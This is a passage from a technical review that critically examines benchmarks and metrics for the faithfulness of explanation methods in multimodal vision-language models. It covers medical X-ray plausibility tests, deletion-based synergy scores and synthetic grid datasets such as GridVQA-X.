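for constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. This sets only a lower limit. If the model ignores the X-ray, the right-hand side is −β, and every explanation passes, including the misleading heat map. Catching that map would take an upper limit as well. The paper's abstract describes a different quantity, namely how removing one modality changes the explanation of another. That version is closer to a test for interaction, like comparing image gradients for two questions.

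**Synergistic faithfulness** applies two tests to each modality while leaving the others intact. Keeping only the features that the explanation highlights should leave the output nearly unchanged, and removing only those features should change it substantially. When either modality alone is enough to produce the output, a perfect explanation can fail the second test, as it does with deletion curves.

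**Unified stability** limits how much an explanation may change when an input changes slightly but keeps its meaning. The limit applies to the explanations of all modalities, including those that were not altered. In one of Agarwal's examples, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog left the model's caption the same, but the explanation now ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy". The criterion can detect such instability, but an explanation that never changes would always pass.

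Agarwal doesn't score existing methods against these criteria. The paper calls for synthetic tasks where each modality's true contribution is known, which would be a more direct check.

### Agreement with expert marks

Medical images offer a good test of plausibility because radiologists have marked many of them. Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *XBENCH*, compared seven CLIP-style models on seven chest X-ray datasets, covering 36 findings and 12,601 cases. They made a map for each finding from the model's cross-attention or from the similarity between text and image regions. Besides the pointing game, they used two measures of overlap between B, the part of the map above a threshold, and R, the region the radiologist marked:

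Dice = 2|B ∩ R| / (|B| + |R|) and IoU = |B ∩ R| / |B ∪ R|.

If the map marks 10 squares, the radiologist marks 20 and they share 6, Dice is 12/30 = 0.4 and IoU is 6/24 = 0.25. Both scores depend on the threshold that decides which squares the map marks. Choosing the threshold that gave the highest score, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised Dice by 11.8 points for one model and 0.4 points for another.

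The best model, CARZero, hit the marked region in 61.6% of cases on ChestX-ray14 and 39.1% on VinDr-CXR, compared with 7.4% and 2.5% for ordinary CLIP. On VinDr-CXR, CARZero scored 76% for enlarged hearts but 38% for nodules and masses. The heart's size may explain part of that difference, since large regions inflate pointing scores.

Across the seven models, pointing accuracy correlated closely with the ability to recognise findings (R² = 0.92), so the maps reflect something that good models have learned. But XBENCH never alters the marked regions to see whether the predictions change, so a model could get a high score while relying on something else in the X-ray.

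Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran both kinds of test. They hid each of 256 image patches in turn, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, and correlated these drops with its attention map. For MedGemma-4B, fine-tuning all layers raised the pointing score of the attention maps from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the correlation with the effect of hiding patches, measured on another dataset, went from −0.10 to −0.17. The maps matched a radiologist's marks much better without becoming more faithful to the model. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect to explain.

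These correlations are small, and on a third dataset they were slightly positive for MedGemma. Hiding one patch at a time also misses evidence that several patches share. The comparison with ordinary X-ray classifiers is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The paper emphasizes that no vision-language model's map had more than 22% of its weight inside the radiologists' marks, but the map for one classifier used as a positive control had only 21% there.

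For everyday photographs, researchers can compare maps with human attention. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people blurred pictures and recorded which parts they sharpened to answer a question. They concluded that the attention models of the time didn't attend to the same regions as people. Such conclusions depend heavily on the explanation method. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, *GLIMPSE* found a rank correlation with these human maps of −0.15 for Chefer and colleagues' rules applied to all layers, 0.17 for the same rules applied to the last 12 layers, and 0.25 for its own method. Because the model was the same each time, a low correlation doesn't show that a model attends to the wrong regions.

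Human maps can still be good explanations. *GLIMPSE* also used them to rank patches in a deletion test. After 30% of the patches were deleted, the normalised area was 0.589 for the human maps, 0.617 for GLIMPSE and 0.901 for rollout (lower is better). On these questions, the human maps predicted what mattered to the model better than any automatic method did.

### Deleting from both modalities

Ky and colleagues propose a test that removes words and patches together. Their synergistic faithfulness is unrelated to Agarwal's criterion of the same name. Let I_k and T_k be the fraction k of patches and words that an explanation ranks highest, and let I_∅ and T_∅ be the fully masked image and text. For each k, the test computes

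syn_del(k) = f(I \ I_k, T \ T_k) − f(I \ I_k, T) − f(I, T \ T_k) + f(I, T)

syn_ins(k) = f(I_∅ ∪ I_k, T_∅ ∪ T_k) − f(I_∅ ∪ I_k, T_∅) − f(I_∅, T_∅ ∪ T_k) + f(I_∅, T_∅),

and the score is

F_syn = ½ ∫ (syn_ins(k) + syn_del(k)) dk, for k from 0 to 1.

Both expressions are second differences between the top patches and the top words. The rest of the input is visible in syn_del and masked in syn_ins. With K steps, the test runs the model 6K + 2 times.

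Both expressions are zero at k = 0. At k = 1, both equal D, the second difference of the whole image and the whole text, regardless of the ranking. The score therefore measures how early in the ranking the interaction appears, and much of the score depends on the question rather than the explanation.

Suppose only one word and one patch matter. In one model the answer needs both, and in another either is enough. With many small steps, the scores are approximately:

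| Ranking | Both needed (D = +1) | Either enough (D = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Key word and patch first | 1 | −1 |
| Random order, on average | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Key word and patch last | 0 | 0 |

The random ranking scores a third of D because the probability that both key features are in the top fraction k is k², which averages 1/3 over k from 0 to 1. A positive score is therefore evidence of a good explanation only if it exceeds the random baseline.

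The last column shows a serious problem. When either modality alone is enough, the perfect explanation gets the lowest score, which is the failure the new test was meant to correct. Multiplying each score by the sign of D would fix this simple case with almost no extra computation, because the test already computes D at k = 1.

To validate the score, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The index would be impossible to compute over thousands of patches and words, so they used eight players: the explanation's top patches, its top words, and six randomly mixed groups of the remaining patches and words. The index between the first two players averages their second difference over all 64 combinations of visible and masked mixed groups, while F_syn uses only the two in which all six groups are visible or all six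 are masked.

The correlation therefore validates a computational shortcut, which cut the time per question from 281 to 11 seconds. It doesn't show that F_syn identifies faithful explanations, because the explanation's own ranking determined the players. The correlation was 0.90 even for random rankings.

### Eight methods on three models

Ky and colleagues applied the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL. The paper's main text calls the last model InternVL-3.5, but the appendix lists the older InternVL2-2B. They used every question in three benchmarks: RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE; CVBench, which includes questions about counting; and MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need the image. They hid image patches by blurring them heavily and hid words by replacing them with padding, then measured the probability of the answer.

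They also ran the ordinary tests, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area, once for patches and once for words. The patch and word rankings of the eight methods and the random baseline were unrelated (Kendall correlation −0.06), agreeing on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs and disagreeing on 19. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, though with nine entries even 0.50 could be chance (p = 0.08).

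The paper attributes this disagreement to redundancy between image and text. Redundancy may contribute, but a method can also be good at ranking words and bad at ranking patches. On Qwen2.5-VL, the image-based scores of all nine methods lay between −0.005 and 0.008 on every dataset, so their order means very little.

One text-based result looks like an artefact. A random order and its reverse are equally likely, so a random ranking should average zero on insertion minus deletion, but it averaged −0.633 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE. Reusing one random order for every question could explain this, because RePOPE's questions follow the pattern "Is there a person in the image?" and the same words would come first each time.

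The synergistic faithfulness scores, averaged over the three models, were:

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 (0.13) |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 (0.14) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 (0.13) |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 (0.12) |
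| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 (0.12) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 (0.11) |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 (0.11) |
| Token Activation Map | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 (0.11) |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 (0.10) |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful, and that LLaVA-CAM and the Token Activation Map behave more like object detectors. For example, when InternVL counted scarves in a picture, both highlighted a bright red mat. In a regression that accounts for differences between models, datasets and questions, AttnLRP scores 0.029 above random, rollout 0.028, and LLaVA-CAM and the Token Activation Map 0.008.

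With thousands of questions, these average gaps are too large to be chance, except for the tie between AttnLRP and rollout. But they are small. AttnLRP's lead over random is about a quarter of the standard deviation, so the average is little help in deciding which map to trust for a single answer. The researchers also did not score the human boxes on this test, which would have shown roughly how much a method could improve on AttnLRP.

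The ranking of methods also changes between models, and three models are a small sample to generalise from. On MMStar, gradient-weighted rollout was the best method for InternVL, scoring 0.276 against 0.172 for the random baseline. For Qwen2.5-VL, it scored the same as the random baseline, 0.068. On RePOPE, Grad-CAM had the highest score for Qwen2.5-VL.

Rollout's high rank is surprising, since it gives the same map for every possible answer and came near the bottom in *GLIMPSE*'s deletion test, though that test used a larger model, longer answers and only the image. F_syn also measures less than its name suggests. It uses one ranking of patches and one of words, without testing which word goes with which patch, so a method can top the table without identifying any interacting pair.

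F_syn also uses probabilities, so a ranking can score well even if the model's logits are exactly additive.

Better implementations of some methods might change the ranking. Integrated Gradients used only five steps and a black reference image, although the test used a blurred one. AttnLRP ran without a rule that its developers recommend for image encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors.

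The benchmark leaves out MultiSHAP and FIxLIP, which score pairs of features directly. The stated reason is that the computation they need doubles with every added feature. This is true of exact interaction indices, but both methods use sampling. They would still be too slow for thousands of questions, but a comparison on a small sample, with patches grouped into larger squares, should have been feasible. The attention-based methods have therefore beaten only other methods that score one feature at a time.

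## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

When researchers use deletion tests or comparisons with human annotations, they don't know what the correct explanation is. They can instead train a model on artificial data that leave it very few ways to get the answer right. They then have a good idea of how the model works before explaining it, and can judge whether the explanation is right.

### CLEVR-XAI

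Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, took a first step toward such tests using CLEVR's rendered shapes. They generated 10,000 images of three to ten objects each and about 140,000 questions. A program places the objects and writes the questions, so the researchers know exactly which pixels belong to the object each question is about. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the sphere. Their main score, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a heat map's total that lies inside the correct region. If a map's values add up to 10 and 8.5 of that lies on the sphere, the map scores 0.85.

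They trained a small network that answered 98.2% of such single-object questions correctly, then scored its heat maps on the questions it got right:

| Method | Relevance on the target object | Relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 |
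| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The last column is a useful check because the background is a uniform grey and should carry no information apart from the objects' shadows, which the object regions exclude. Only a third of Grad-CAM's relevance fell on objects. Guided backpropagation did fairly well, even though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests because its maps look like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector would outline every object, but about four fifths of guided backpropagation's relevance on objects fell on the right one.

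All the methods' scores are somewhat inflated, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same score. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. Most of the gap between the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation disappeared when the target object was large, with scores of 0.82 and 0.91.

CLEVR-XAI takes the correct region from the question, which works only if the network uses the object that the question asks about. This is a safe assumption for colours, because the answer appears nowhere else in the picture, and the scores for colour questions alone were similar. The correct region is less clear for questions about relations, such as "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", where it could be the cube alone or the cube with everything to its left. Arras and colleagues made three versions of the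 region for complex questions, and the score of layer-wise relevance propagation ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across them. They also applied the explanation methods only to the image, so their benchmark can't test whether a method connects the right words with the right objects.

### GridVQA-X: two models with the same architecture

In GridVQA-X, published in June 2026, Belsare and colleagues control what the model learns as well as its inputs. They trained two copies of MDETR on questions about grids of coloured shapes. The spatial model learned from grids where the answer depends on the objects' positions, while the shortcut model learned from grids where counting the objects that match the question's colour and shape was enough. Both models had the same architecture and loss function, so any difference between them comes from the data, and a faithful explanation method should show it.

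Take the question "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" and a small grid of the kind the spatial model sees:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue pentagon | | | blue pentagon | |
| | | red circle | | blue pentagon |
| | blue pentagon | | yellow square | |

The correct answer is two, but a model that ignores "left of the red circle" counts four. In the shortcut model's version of this grid, columns 4 and 5 would contain other shapes, leaving only two blue pentagons. The red circle, which Belsare and colleagues call an anchor, would still be there, but the model could answer correctly without it by counting every blue pentagon.

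Some questions have two or three anchors. For example, a question may ask for the number of blue pentagons left of the red circle and above the yellow square. For each condition, the program that generates the spatial model's grids looks for a cell that breaks that condition but satisfies all the others, and puts a blue pentagon there. A model that drops either condition then counts at least one pentagon too many. On dense grids with two anchors, dropping one condition gave the right answer only about 16% to 17% of the time.

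The training worked. The shortcut model scored 100% on its own grids and 49% on the spatial model's, while the spatial model scored 100% on nearly every kind of question in its own data. The 49% is an average over 38 kinds of question, and the shortcut model did much better on those that involve no spatial relation, getting 80% to 100% of them right. When it had to count objects in a spatial relation, it averaged 20% on sparse grids and under 3% on dense ones. It scored a little over half on yes-or-no questions about such relations, which is close to guessing.

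Existing models would not have worked as the spatial model. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, averaged 29% on the same relational counting questions when the grids were sparse and 11% when they were dense.

The spatial model's perfect accuracy doesn't show exactly what it computes, even though the researchers know which shortcuts they blocked. In one group of its counting questions, the kind of object to be counted was the most common kind in the grid 99% of the time. The model could therefore have worked out what to count from the picture and used the question only for the relation. I doubt that it did, because this shortcut would often fail on other questions in its training data.

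### What the five methods reported

Belsare and colleagues tested three methods that produce heat maps: MultiViz's second-order gradients, MultiSHAP and DIME. They scored them by relevance mass, as in CLEVR-XAI, and by overlap with the correct objects (IoU). MultiSHAP in particular needed such a test, because Wang and Wang had evaluated it only on photographs, for which nobody knows the correct interaction scores. On sparse grids, with each model explained on its own data, the averages were:

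| Method | Relevance mass, spatial model | Relevance mass, shortcut model | Overlap, spatial model | Overlap, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

MultiViz gave the two models the same relevance mass, and its maps were scattered fragments that hardly overlapped with the objects. DIME's maps were diffuse. When the task was only to count objects of a given kind, the spatial model's relevance mass under DIME rose from 0.27 on sparse grids to 0.41 on dense ones, but the overlap stayed at about 0.28. The mass rose because correct objects filled more of the grid, not because the maps became more precise. A map spread over the whole grid would also have scored higher.

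MultiSHAP located objects much better, but its score was higher for the shortcut model than for the spatial one. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the method inherently favours models that match features one by one over those that reason about relations.

Belsare and colleagues also tested EMAP and InterSHAP, which report an overall amount of interaction. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to cross-modal interaction, which they call hallucinated synergy. For the spatial model, EMAP's share fell from 0.821 to 0.673 as questions went from one anchor to three, and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629. They had expected the share to rise with each extra constraint for the spatial model and to stay level for the shortcut model, so they count the fall as a failure too.

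The verdict on MultiViz looks right, and DIME's maps were too vague to show how either model worked. The case against MultiSHAP, EMAP and InterSHAP is much weaker.

### MultiSHAP and the look-alike objects

The scores of 0.616 and 0.689 come from different sets of pictures, one for each model. On the shortcut model's grids, every blue pentagon is also a correct target, so a perfectly faithful map would highlight the pentagons the model counts and score very well. The spatial model's grids contain look-alikes in the wrong places, and any relevance a map assigns to them lowers its score.

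The results for individual kinds of question fit this explanation. Averaging MultiSHAP's published scores separately for questions with and without a spatial relation gives:

| Questions | Spatial model, sparse | Shortcut model, sparse | Spatial model, dense | Shortcut model, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial relation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Spatial relation | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

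Without a spatial relation, both models can answer by counting, and their MultiSHAP scores are nearly equal. The gap appears only where both the models and their pictures differ. A cleaner test is to explain both models on the spatial model's grids, where a faithful map of the shortcut model should cover all four pentagons in the example. Belsare and colleagues included this condition, and it deserves more weight than the comparison on separate grids.

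They have a second complaint about MultiSHAP, that it highlights look-alikes even when it explains the spatial model. This probably follows from how the method averages. Suppose the spatial model counts every visible pentagon when it can't see the word "left" or can't see the red circle. Consider the interaction between the word "pentagons" and a look-alike in column 4. There are four contexts, depending on whether "left" and the circle are visible:

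- In three of them, at least one is hidden, the model counts the look-alike, and the second difference is 1.
- In the fourth, both are visible, the model excludes the look-alike, and the second difference is 0.

The look-alike gets 0.75 with equal weights, as in MultiSHAP's printed algorithm, and 2/3 with Shapley weights. A pentagon in column 1 counts in all four contexts and gets 1. The map would show the look-alike almost as brightly as a true target, although covering it would not change the answer to the full question. The same thing happened to "dog" and its patch in the "no dog" example. Masking "left" and looking at MDETR's answers would show whether it really falls back on counting everything.

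### Counting what the question names is an interaction

The paper's abstract calls the shortcut cross-modal, but its section on training calls it "unimodal". Cross-modal is correct, because the model has to read the question to know what to count and look at the picture to count it.

An example shows that this can't be additive. One grid has three blue pentagons and one yellow circle, and another has one blue pentagon and three yellow circles. Suppose the model's logit for the answer "three" is 4 when three objects match the question and 0 otherwise. The logits for the first and second grids are then 4 and 0 when the question is about pentagons, and 0 and 4 when it is about circles. These are the same four logits as in the earlier example of a model that responds only to whether text and image match. The additive projection replaces all four with 2, so the projected model can't answer either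 question.

The shortcut model is therefore interactive by Hessel and Lee's definition, so a large interaction is the correct result from EMAP. The 60% is harder to judge because EMAP produces a second set of predictions, not a percentage, and the figure depends on how one converts the difference between the two sets into a share. Some additive part is expected, since a crowded grid makes high counts more likely whatever the question.

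The paper's main text also misdescribes EMAP as a search for the smallest adversarial input change that alters the model's answer, though the appendix describes it correctly. Belsare and colleagues explain the 60% by saying that the shortcut fails if either modality is masked and that EMAP misclassifies this as deep synergy. But EMAP doesn't mask anything, and it doesn't measure depth.

### Should the share rise with the number of constraints?

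EMAP and InterSHAP report interaction as a share rather than an amount, so a question with three spatial conditions could score lower than a question with one, even though it probably requires more interaction.

One reason is that extra conditions make the answer easier to guess from the text. Few objects satisfy three conditions at once, and on sparse grids the most common answer to one group of three-anchor questions was "1", which was correct 37.2% of the time. A model can learn to expect a low number whenever it reads a long question. Suppose that the correct answer is "1" and the model gives it these probabilities:

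| Input | One anchor | Three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Image only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Text only | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second difference | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| InterSHAP | 88% | 68% |

The image alone adds nothing in either case. The text's own effect rises from 0.10 to 0.27, so the interaction accounts for less, and InterSHAP falls by 20 points. The calculation does not depend on how many spatial relations the model worked out. This may not fully explain the published drop, but it shows that a faithful measure can produce such a drop.

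InterSHAP also could have risen by at most 7.9 points, because it was already 92.1% with one anchor. Both measures treat the whole image as one input and the whole question as another, so they can't count comparisons made within the image, such as one between the positions of a pentagon and a circle.

InterSHAP fell as Wenderoth and colleagues added modalities, and they suspected that changes in the task were the cause, which may also be true here. A fairer test would hold the text-only prediction constant across questions with one, two and three anchors, for example by balancing the answers within each group.

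### Any interaction, the right pairs and the right relation

GridVQA-X judges all five methods by whether they detect spatial reasoning, but the methods were built to measure different things. For the question about blue pentagons, the correct results for the two models would be:

| What one wants to know | Spatial model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model combine text and image at all? | Yes | Yes |
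| Which words does it combine with which objects? | "blue pentagons" with the pentagons, "red circle" with the circle | "blue pentagons" with the pentagons |
| Does it apply the relation "left of"? | Yes | No |

EMAP and InterSHAP address only the question in the top row. The answer is the same for both models, so we shouldn't expect either measure to distinguish them. MultiSHAP, DIME and MultiViz are meant to show which words and objects matter. The models differ in whether the circle matters, so a good map of the shortcut model should not highlight the circle.

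The relation involves at least three things (the word "left", the pentagon and the circle), so a score for a single pair can't represent it. Such a score could give a hint, for example if "left" interacts with the circle's patch in one model and not in the other, but a heat map summed over all the words would hide that difference.

A second difference can detect the relation directly if the analyst replaces the blank inputs with meaningful alternatives. Take a grid with one blue pentagon and one red circle. Put the pentagon on the left or on the right, and ask how many blue pentagons are left of the circle or right of it:

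| Question | Pentagon on the left | Pentagon on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "left of" | 1 | 0 |
| "right of" | 0 | 1 |

For the spatial model, the second difference in the count is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The shortcut model answers 1 in all four cases, so its second difference is zero. The test takes four runs on ordinary grids and questions, with nothing masked. Unlike a heat map, it requires the analyst to suspect a particular relation in advance. On photographs, the analyst would also have to move an object convincingly, which is trivial on a grid.

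Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that their grids lack the noise and ambiguity of real images and cover only spatial relations and simple attributes. There is little reason to trust a method on photographs if it fails on these clean images, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on photographs.

### Other tests with planted interactions

Testing with a formula instead of a trained network removes any doubt about what the model computes. Wenderoth and colleagues used XOR to compare InterSHAP with three other measures, including SHAPE, which estimates how much performance improves when modalities cooperate. All four gave low values when one modality was enough and much higher ones when both were needed. They no longer agreed on trained networks. Where one modality was enough, SHAPE showed a gain of 16.5 F1 points from cooperation, while InterSHAP was close to zero. When both modalities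 carried the same information, SHAPE was −47.1. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute these results to the way SHAPE masks inputs and calculates its baseline.

Synergy estimated by partial information decomposition was higher for the network trained on random labels (0.48) than for the network that had learned XOR (0.39). As with InterSHAP, a high value therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful.

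Other planted datasets test estimates of information. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* uses logical functions such as XOR and OR, for which the exact decomposition is known, and mixtures of Gaussians in which the joint distribution changes while each modality keeps the same distribution. Neither modality alone can therefore explain a change in the score. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) assigns each example one type of interaction and replaces the dimensions that carry the other types with noise. A dataset might be one quarter unique information and three quarters redundant, and a method can be checked on each example as well as on the average. Both papers plant the interaction in the data, so a network trained on these examples could still solve them in an unplanned way.

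*InfMasking* (2026), which introduces a training method, tests what its models learn on Trifeature, a dataset with constructed synergy labels, but computes InterSHAP only on four other datasets. Over eight training runs with different random seeds, the method raised InterSHAP from 0.25% to 8.91% on MUTE and from 3.81% to 6.73% on MAMI. The increases are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005 and p = 0.003), but the correct answer for these datasets isn't known, so we can't say whether 8.91% is close to the true share. Running InterSHAP on the Trifeature models would help check its accuracy.

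GridVQA-X lacks a control model with no cross-modal interaction, and the "Spurious XOR" data in *SynIB* (2026) could be used to train one. Each of two modalities encodes a random bit, and the label is their XOR. One modality also contains a shortcut, a signal that correlates with the label by itself, and researchers can set its strength from absent to dominant. There are only 300 training examples, so a network could easily learn the shortcut instead of XOR.

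*SynIB* uses these data to test a training method, but they would work equally well for testing explanation methods. This shortcut is unimodal, so a network that relies on it entirely can be additive, and EMAP and InterSHAP should then show almost no interaction. Both should show more as the shortcut weakens and networks have to learn XOR. One could also check directly what each network learned by changing the shortcut in the 30,000 test examples while keeping both bits fixed, and counting how many predictions change.
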